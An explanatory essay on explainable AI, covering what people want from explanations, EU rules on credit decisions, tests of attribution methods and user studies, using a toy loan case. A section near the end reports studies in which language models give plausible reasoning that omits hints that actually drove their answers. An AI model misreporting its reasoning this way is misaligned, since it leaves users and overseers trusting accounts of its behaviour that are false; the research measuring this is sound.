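The most probable explanation isn't always the best one. In Hilton's discussion of the Challenger disaster, the presence of oxygen is certain and the faulty seals are only a likely cause, but the seals are still the better explanation because the listener already knows about the oxygen. Hilton concludes that being true or likely is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

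### Simple, general and familiar explanations

Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Some participants read an explanation of only one symptom (she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis, or has a stomach virus). Others read that she has all three problems, and still others read that she is pregnant. People preferred the pregnancy explanation, which accounts for all her symptoms with a single cause.

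The design separates a preference for general explanations from a preference for simple ones. A stomach virus and a pregnancy are each a single cause, but the pregnancy explains more, so people who choose it over the virus prefer the more general explanation. The three separate problems together explain just as much as the pregnancy, so people who choose the pregnancy over them do so because it is simpler.

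Tania Lombrozo saw another possible reason for the second result. Nobody had told the participants how common each condition was. If they assumed that each had an independent one in ten chance, the three separate problems would occur together only once in 1,000 cases, and pregnancy would be the more likely explanation. So she ran similar experiments in which some participants learned how common each disease was. In some of these, the separate diseases were together more likely than the single one. For instance, two independent diseases that each affect one person in 20 would occur together in one person in 400, making the pair more common than a single disease that affects one in 1,000.

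People still leaned towards the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The bias shrank again when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the combination directly, which suggests that it came partly from difficulty combining probabilities and only partly from a preference for simple explanations.

People don't always favour fewer causes. Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant. Participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more probable than "Fred was hungry", although a combination can never be more probable than one of its parts. In later studies by McClure and Hilton, people made the same kind of error about probability but usually thought the goal alone, such as satisfying hunger, was the best explanation. They wanted a precondition, such as having money, mentioned when it was unlikely to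 be met, for example if Fred were usually broke.

The philosopher Paul Thagard's criteria for an explanation are simplicity, generality and coherence, which is how well the explanation fits what a person already believes. Miller considers these three at least as important as likelihood for judging whether people will find an explanation useful.

None of them guarantees that an explanation is right about the case at hand. Suppose a program searched for the simplest and most general explanation of the loan model's rejections. It might choose "unsteady income", which is a single cause, fits what most people believe about lenders, and accounts for four of the five kinds of rejected applicant, but not for Ana's kind.

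### Explanation as conversation

Hilton points out that the verb "explain" needs three things: someone who explains, something to explain, and someone to explain it to. In his conversational model, the explainer first works out the causes and then presents them so as to close a gap in the other person's knowledge. The second stage follows the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had sorted into four groups. A letter to Ana could break any of them:

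| Grice's maxim | What it asks of a speaker | A letter that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your income was too unsteady" |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | All eight rows of the decision table |
| Relation | Be relevant | "You have a steady income" |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "D = 0, H = 0" |

Several experiments show people following these rules. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then had to explain the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George, others that the partner knew about the circumstances, and others that the partner knew nothing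 about either. Participants adjusted their explanations, picking an unusual factor they thought the partner hadn't heard about.

Listeners expect the details they are given to be relevant, so irrelevant ones can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about David, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The participants apparently assumed that nobody would have mentioned the facts if they didn't matter. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the researchers said that they had picked the facts at random. If a lender sends Ana the scores for 30 inputs, she may likewise give less weight to the two that decided her case.

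People also consider who is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident from either a bystander or one of the drivers. Participants trusted the bystander more. They later remembered false assumptions as facts if the bystander had made them, even when they had seen the correct facts themselves, but not if the driver had. Miller expects users to be similarly suspicious of software that has an obvious interest in winning their trust.

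Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned the idea of closing a gap in someone's knowledge into mathematics. They represent what the explainee knows as a set of situations that she considers possible. A good explanation rules some of them out, until she can identify the cause. Their theory also covers uncertainty about how the system works. Suppose Ana has narrowed the lender's policy down to two possibilities:

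- Approve if income is steady and either debt is low or history is long.
- Approve if income is steady, debt is low and history is long.

The explanation "Your high debt and short history counted against you" is true under both policies, so she can't learn from it which one the lender uses. If the lender instead says "Either low debt or a long history would have been enough", she can rule out the second policy.

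One message often isn't enough, because an answer may prompt another question. When Miller's imaginary arthropod program gives an animal's eight legs as the reason for labelling it a spider, the person asks how it got that number, and it highlights the legs it counted. The person then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in everyday explanations are arguments that back up a claim. If Ana denied that her debt was high, the lender would have to show her the record before the rest of its explanation could help her.

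The philosopher Douglas Walton worked out rules for such dialogues, including how to end them. Someone who says "I understand" may be wrong, so Walton has the explainer ask a new question that the explainee can't answer by repeating what she has heard. Ana's lender might ask her whether the model would approve someone with a steady income, high debt and a long history. If she says yes, she has understood the OR in the rule. Walton also lets either side stop for practical reasons, since otherwise some dialogues would never finish.

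### Whether software should copy these habits

Miller suggests that a program meant to build trust could give an explanation's simplicity, generality and coherence as much weight as its likelihood, or even more. The program would then sometimes give people an explanation because they will accept it rather than because it is the best supported, which would be worrying in a lender's software.

A lender can mislead an applicant by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, held her job for ten more years and asked for $100,000 less, but doesn't tell her that it would also have approved it if she had been a man.

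Pamuk makes a political version of this objection in *Beyond Transparency*. She argues that whoever chooses which counterfactual to mention gains power over the person who receives it. She imagines a child protection agency using an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting mental health treatment. The advice might be correct, and parents would have little choice but to follow it. But they couldn't see what other changes would have worked, or whether the agency had chosen this one for their benefit. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in public, by standards that people have agreed on through politics.

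One reply is that every explainer has to select causes. A complete causal history would be useless to Ana, and even a random choice of causes would favour some over others. Selection also need not deceive anyone. Hilton treats truth as a minimum requirement, and an explainer can meet it by using people's preferences only to choose among real causes.

That reply deals only with false explanations, and every statement in the bank's letter to the woman was true. Taylor (2023) offers a better test in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. A satisfactory explanation has to identify factors that made a difference to the decision, and it has to suit the purpose for which the person wants it. The bank's letter might help the woman change the result, but it leaves out what she would need to judge whether the decision was fair. Taylor doubts that opaque systems can often supply explanations this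 good, and recommends paying more attention to their outcomes.

There is also some evidence that people want more than one or two causes. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they covered). Users understood the system most accurately when explanations were both sound and complete, though these took more effort. They liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. Complete but unsound explanations taught them more than incomplete ones did but reduced their trust. This is some evidence against the view that people rarely expect a full explanation, although users of a music site may have more patience for detail than an applicant reading a rejection letter.

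Human preferences seem a reasonable guide to what an explainer should put first and how it should phrase it, but they are a bad guide to what it may leave out. The lender could begin Ana's letter with her debt, because she can act on it, and then mention her history in half a sentence. With 100 causes, the letter couldn't cover them all this way, and she would have to ask for the rest. But the woman in Martens and colleagues' example wouldn't know to ask about her sex if she had no reason to suspect it mattered, so a regulator would need to see the causes the bank left out.

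### Programs that tailor and phrase explanations

Some early explanation software adapted to what its user knew. Weiner's BLAH kept a simple record of the user's knowledge and left those things out of its explanations, an approach for which Weiner cited Grice. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from the early 1990s, explained complex principles through dialogue. It estimated the user's knowledge and level of expertise, asked questions such as "Do you know X?", and updated its estimates when the user asked for clarification. Cawsey tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison. Miller thinks interest in dialogue faded because newer research had to concentrate on simplifying models that people couldn't interpret.

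A few later programs copied particular human habits. People tend to explain things by lasting features and overlook circumstances. Bekele and colleagues applied this to a program that judges whether two photographs show the same person. Its explanations mention lasting features such as age or hair colour when it judges that the photographs show different people, and passing ones such as clothes when it judges that they show the same person. The researchers had not yet evaluated it when Miller wrote his review.

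Language models have made explanations much easier to phrase. One program computes an attribution or a counterfactual, and a language model turns the result into a letter or answers questions about it. (A language model's account of its own reasoning raises different problems.) This is clearly needed, because Martens and colleagues consider it an incoherent explanation to send a set of SHAP scores to a rejected applicant with no technical background.

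A language model that sees only the scores can't add information they lack, however well it writes. Ana's Shapley values don't show whether she must fix both of her problems or just one. If the language model writes "paying off your debt would get you the loan", it is guessing, and the guess will read just like a fact to Ana. Martens and colleagues note that estimated SHAP scores can single out different inputs when someone reruns the calculation with a different random seed. A language model could write an equally convincing letter about each set of inputs.

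It is safer to give the language model more information, as Lera-Leri and colleagues did when they supplied a graph of the degree-planning constraints. For the loan model, the program could supply the counterfactuals along with the scores. In a dialogue, the program could also submit altered forms to the loan model. If Ana asked how paying off her debt would change the result, the answer would come from the loan model, and the language model would only have to put it into words.

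### What the law requires a lender to explain

The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled in February 2025 on what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided "meaningful information about the logic involved", or had at least not properly explained why it couldn't. A second court had to enforce that decision and was unsure what the company must do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

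A company's explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company has to describe its "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must let an authority or a court weigh the interests on both sides instead of deciding for itself to withhold the information.

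This standard allows less selection of causes than everyday conversation does. A letter that mentioned only Ana's debt would be true, simple and relevant, but if the lender had also recorded her credit history wrongly, she wouldn't know that the error had led to the refusal and so couldn't challenge it. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm.

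The court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation, whose rules on automated decisions cover those made without a human. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, giving people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even if a human made the final decision. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Since only the "main" elements are required, the organisation has to choose which to mention. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry federation, so a lender like Ana's would fall under the article.

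It is less clear whether she could use this right yet. As amended, *Article 113* of the Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 isn't among the listed exceptions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to Article 86 either. On a plain reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August. But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit, those rules start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

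## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A letter about Ana's rejection can be clear and relevant but wrong about the model, and she can't tell by reading it. Someone has to check it against the model, and Merry and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A derivation from the model's formulas shows that a claim must hold. An experiment, such as switching off part of the model and observing its output, shows only that the claim fits the cases tested. The loan model has just eight kinds of applicant, so its explainer can test them all, which establishes a claim as firmly as a derivation would. For larger models, researchers mostly have to rely on experiments.

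### Fidelity where it matters

Fidelity is the usual check for a surrogate. Bodria and colleagues describe a version that compares the surrogate with the black box on the records used to train the surrogate. A surrogate that has memorised those records can get a misleadingly high score, so it is safer to use new ones.

Even on new records, an explanation can score well on average and still fail on the case someone is asking about. Four simple surrogates for the loan model each matched it on 7/8 of all applicants. If the explainer scores them only on Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one entry, three of the surrogates get 3/4. The other, "Approve if at least two of the three inputs are favourable", gets all four right, but it describes the lender's policy poorly because it approves some people without a steady income.

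So the best surrogate for Ana's questions isn't the best one for a regulator's. Ana's surrogate also gets its perfect local score only on single changes, and would give the wrong prediction if she lost her job but improved both other entries.

### Deletion and insertion

An attribution doesn't predict outputs, so researchers can't check it by counting how often it matches the model's outputs. A deletion test removes the inputs with the highest scores first and records how the output changes. If the scores are right, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts with the inputs missing and adds them back. Bodria and colleagues also describe faithfulness, the correlation between the inputs' scores and the effects of removing them. It runs from −1 to 1.

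The explainer can "remove" one of Ana's entries by averaging the model's output over both of the entry's possible values. Removing her debt or her history moves the output from 0 to 1/2, while removing her income leaves it at 0. The correlation between these changes and the sizes of the scores is 1 for LIME's narrowest fit and −1 for its widest, so the test correctly rejects the widest fit as an account of Ana's case. But the correlation is also 1 for her Shapley values, even though they give income a score of 5/24 and the narrowest fit gives it 0, because the correlation checks only the pattern of the scores.

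Removing one input at a time also misses inputs that can replace each other. If an applicant has everything in her favour, removing either debt or history alone has no effect, because her long history or low debt is enough without the other. Neither input would seem to matter, but removing both lowers the output to 3/4.

Photographs raise a further problem, because any part that is removed has to be replaced with something. A classifier that has never seen a grey square in the middle of a dog may change its answer because the picture is strange, not because the missing patch was important. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, fill the gap with a blurred copy of the same region, which keeps the picture closer to a normal one and reduces the problem without removing it.

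Another remedy, called Remove and Retrain, trains a new model on data without the supposedly important inputs, so that the model is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. This requires the training data and the ability to train models, which Ana's lawyer wouldn't have. It also tests a different model from the one that made the decision. If every applicant over 40 has a long credit history and no younger one does, a lender that removed history could train an equally accurate model that used age. The unchanged accuracy would wrongly suggest that the old model had not relied on history.

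### Scrambling the model

Researchers can also leave the input alone and damage the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network forgets it. They ran two tests:

- They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left.
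- They shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can repeat its training labels but can't label new pictures better than chance.

They then compared the maps before and after, using measures such as the rank correlation between pixels.

| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient (the simplest saliency map) | changed |
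| Grad-CAM | changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Integrated gradients | signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative ones at each layer on the way back to the image, which produces crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from those pictures, and online workers found its results easier to read. A picture can therefore help people identify an object and still reveal little about what the network learned.

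An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, helps explain the failures. It uses no trained model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues show how a simple convolutional network can produce the same effect. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same across a plain area but changes at an edge, so even a network with random weights can produce an outline. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the shape of a bird can show through whatever the gradients are. The bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation when the map showed only the size of each score, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when the map kept the signs.

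Critics have since questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and an untrained one might both respond to it, and their correct maps would then look alike. They built tasks in which they knew the correct map. In one, each picture put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from one group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one.

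Binder and colleagues raise two further objections to the randomisation test. Random noise scores extremely well because two unrelated patches of noise have nothing in common, so the test favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. The test also randomises a network's upper layers while leaving the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so an accurate map should be dark there both before and after randomisation, yet the test penalises maps for staying the same. In their own deletion test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test.

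If a method's maps stay the same whatever the task, they can't be explaining the model, which is a good reason to reject the method. But passing this test proves little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but maps of random noise would have changed too.

### Stability

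Two applicants who are almost identical should usually get similar explanations. Bodria and colleagues measure this with

L = max ‖eₓ − eₓ′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x is the person's record, eₓ is its explanation, and x′ ranges over similar records. A small L means that explanations change little when records change little.

A large L isn't always a fault. Ana and Ben differ only in their debt, but debt scores −7/24 in her Shapley values and +7/24 in his. The change is correct, because the model rejected her and approved him. Similarly, a lender might approve requests for up to £2,000 or at least £4,000 and reject everything in between. The smallest change that would get a £2,900 request approved is a decrease, while for a £3,100 request it is an increase. Any method that gives the right direction for both requests has to switch somewhere between them, however close together they are.

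Variation between runs is easier to judge. In LIME it comes from random sampling, and taking more samples can reduce it.

Retraining is a different matter, because it changes the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model.
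- It is stable, meaning that it survives retraining.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every input with no ties.

For the proof, suppose that income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. Training may then produce a model that relies more on income or an equally good one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that reflects the model has to differ between the two, so one that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie.

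Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They fix this by training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which brings the share of reversed rankings below 1 per cent but leaves some inputs tied. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what the data supports, but is less suitable for Ana, who is asking about the one model that rejected her. If that model relied on income, it is true to say so even if next month's model will rely on something else. An average over 25 models might not describe any of them.

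### When methods disagree

Without a correct answer to check against, practitioners often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared most about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

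(number of inputs in both explanations' top k) / k

Rank agreement also requires each shared input to hold the same position in both lists.

They compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one in ten positions held the same word. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the pieces the methods scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

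The methods also disagree about Ana, whose case is simple enough to show why:

| Method | Steady income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrowest fit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, widest fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, compared with everyone | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
| Shapley values, compared with approved applicants | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Integrated gradients from an applicant with nothing favourable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
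| Integrated gradients from an applicant with everything favourable | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Sufficient reason | not included | included | included |
| Counterfactuals | no change needed | enough to change this alone | enough to change this alone |

Every row is a correct calculation. Some of the disagreement is only notation. LIME's weight of 1 means that low debt would help, and the Shapley score of −7/24 means that high debt hurt, so comparing their signs would show a conflict where there is none. The other differences arise mostly because the methods compare her with different people.

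Each method in the table answers its own question correctly, but Ana is asking only some of those questions. For a real model, nobody would have the rule to work this out from, and data scientists mostly don't try to. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of a network trained on COMPAS data and asked which they would rely on. Kernel SHAP was a popular choice when it was one of the two. In 33 per cent of cases, participants chose a method for its theory or its publication date, and in 32 per cent because one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants said they came across such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, and another 36 per cent had no way to resolve the conflict.

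Choosing the explanation that matches intuition defeats the purpose of the check, since an explanation is most useful when the model does something its makers didn't expect. Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence that they are right. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, so they can share the same error. Engineers can even produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to control, during training, how much explainers disagree about the model.

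### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by building a case in which they know what the explanation should find. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the label.
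- In the balanced version, half of each carried it, so it was no clue.
- In the plain version, no photograph carried it.

They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. These are the AUC scores, multiplied by 100:

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
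| Plain | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data did much worse when the watermark stopped being a clue, so they had clearly been using it. Therefore, an attribution method that reveals what a network has learned should give the watermark much more importance in those networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues tested five popular methods, including integrated gradients, and measured how much importance each assigned to the watermarked area compared with the whole picture. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this measure, but whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. In a well-known earlier result, an attribution map exposed a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark. The map may therefore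 have highlighted the watermark partly because it was easy to see.

Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may have been accurate. Even the networks trained on plain photographs did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, falling from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test, so the watermark affected their outputs. A network trained on balanced data might also detect the watermark in order to ignore it, and so use it even though it isn't a clue. Clark and colleagues discarded the scores' signs, which had carried much of the information in the randomisation tests. But none of this explains why the maps looked so similar for networks that relied on the watermark as a clue and networks that didn't. An engineer who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps couldn't have told which kind of network it came from.

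### A limit on complete and linear methods

Better engineering might fix some of these failures, but others follow from how the scores are defined. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" here means that the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline or average output, which is not what the word means in Caraker and colleagues' theorem. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores.

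The theorem shows that such methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. A lender with only one input, the amount requested, shows how this happens. Suppose that requests for £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000 are equally common, and that an applicant asks for £3,000:

| Amount | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | reject | approve |
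| £2,000 | reject | approve |
| £3,000 | reject | reject |
| £4,000 | approve | reject |
| £5,000 | approve | reject |
| **Average output** | **2/5** | **2/5** |
| **Score for the applicant's amount** | **−2/5** | **−2/5** |

Both lenders reject the applicant and approve two-fifths of requests. Because there is only one input, completeness forces its score to be 0 − 2/5 in both cases. The score therefore can't show that she should ask for more from lender A and less from lender B.

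Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. If a model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's score depends on its own curve in the same way, and that curve can bend up or down near the applicant without changing the score.

The theorem shows that the scores can mislead people, but it doesn't show that they do so for most real models. It assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, an assumption that neural networks easily satisfy. But someone who already knew that asking for less never hurts an application could rule out lender A. The scores also have fewer ways to mislead about a yes/no input than about an amount, because a yes/no input has only one other value to try.

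Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The applicant's question can be answered with two queries, one for £2,000 and one for £4,000. The three changes to Ana's form, each to a single entry, worked the same way and answered her question more directly than any of her scores did.

### Should an irrelevant input score zero?

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to Shapley values on different grounds. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they call an input relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. The only sufficient reason for the decision about Ana is her high debt and short history together, so her income is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is +5/24.

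That is smaller than the scores for debt and history, so the ranking at least puts her income last. This isn't guaranteed. Suppose a lender looks at income and at whether the applicant has a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card. It approves people who have a steady income and exactly one of the three debts, on the theory that people with none are untested and people with more are overstretched. An applicant with a steady income and no debts is rejected. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, her scores are:

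| Input | In her sufficient reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | no | +0.17 |
| No mortgage | yes | −0.12 |
| No car loan | yes | −0.12 |
| No credit card | yes | −0.12 |

Shapley values can give the largest score to the only irrelevant input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant input can score zero. These results concern exact Shapley values, so a better approximation wouldn't help.

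However, the two methods answer different questions. A sufficient reason is a set of entries that guaranteed this rejection. A Shapley value measures how much an entry moves the model's average output as the explainer learns about the applicant. Learning that Ana has a steady income raises her expected chance of approval from 3/8 to 3/4, so a positive score for income is correct by that measure. Relevance is also not the only reasonable standard, since it doesn't measure how much an input matters and it counts combinations of entries that may never occur.

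The reply defends the mathematics but not the usual way of presenting the scores. Software often ranks inputs by the size of their scores, and people read the top inputs as the reasons for the decision. The applicant with no debts would read that income mattered most, although no change to her income could have got her the loan.

All of this assumes an honest explainer, but people can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

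### Language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in a way that fits all four of Miller's findings about what people want from an explanation. It can contrast the answer with the one the user expected, pick out one or two causes, leave out statistics and suit the reader. The explanation can still be false, because a model that has learned to write plausible reasons for people's decisions can write equally plausible reasons for its own.

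The usual test, like the changes to Ana's form, is to alter something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the alteration. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even where it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

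Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit information that the model used. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

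The test covers only one planted influence, so the figures don't mean that 75 or 61 per cent of the reasoning was false. A chain of reasoning can leave out the hint and still contain steps the model really used, or it may mention the hint and be wrong about everything else. To test the other steps, researchers can delete or alter them and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a language model had rejected Ana's application and written in its letter that her debt was too high. The explainer could resubmit the form with low debt and nothing else changed. If the model still rejected her, the reason in the letter would be at best incomplete. If it approved her, the explainer would know that debt mattered but would still have to test her history, her income and anything else on the form that the letter didn't mention, such as her name.

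## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person it is meant for. That person might misread it, skip it, or wrongly think they have understood it. Guidotti and colleagues found that nobody had seriously measured whether explanations help people, and Miller warned against relying on researchers' intuition. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and watch what they do.

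### What researchers can measure

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use:

| Level | Who takes part | A test for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | the people who will use the explanations, doing their real work | loan officers decide on real applications, some with explanations and some without |
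| Human-grounded | any people, doing a simplified task | online workers guess what the model will decide about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program counts the conditions in a rule or measures its fidelity |

Tests without people and tests with simplified tasks are easier to run, but their results may not apply to real decisions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a warning from Buçinca and colleagues that neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their ability to predict the model's output was a good guide to how well they made decisions with its help.

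Suppose the lender employs a loan officer who sees the model's recommendation for each applicant and then makes the final decision. Researchers could measure:

- her satisfaction with the explanations
- her ability to predict what the model will recommend for a new applicant
- whether she notices that the model is wrong about Cleo
- how many of her decisions are correct
- whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong

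Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The number of correct decisions doesn't distinguish them, as three officers who each decide on all eight kinds of applicant show:

| Officer | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Overrules the model on Cleo and Ben | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
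| Overrules the model on Cleo only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 8 |

Only the officer who overrules the model only on Cleo does better than the model would have on its own. If she also does better than she would have on her own, researchers call the result synergy or complementary performance.

### How few papers test with people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

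The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "user" or "human" followed by words such as "test", "trial" or "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7 per cent. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers included a test with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably the better estimate for prominent work, because it doesn't depend on the wording of an abstract.

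Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people work better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which all versions gave the same prediction in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

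In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input version with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate than people's adjusted ones.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula could see why, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't see it. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula also made worse estimates than those who couldn't, and people with no model did best. A second experiment,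 with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

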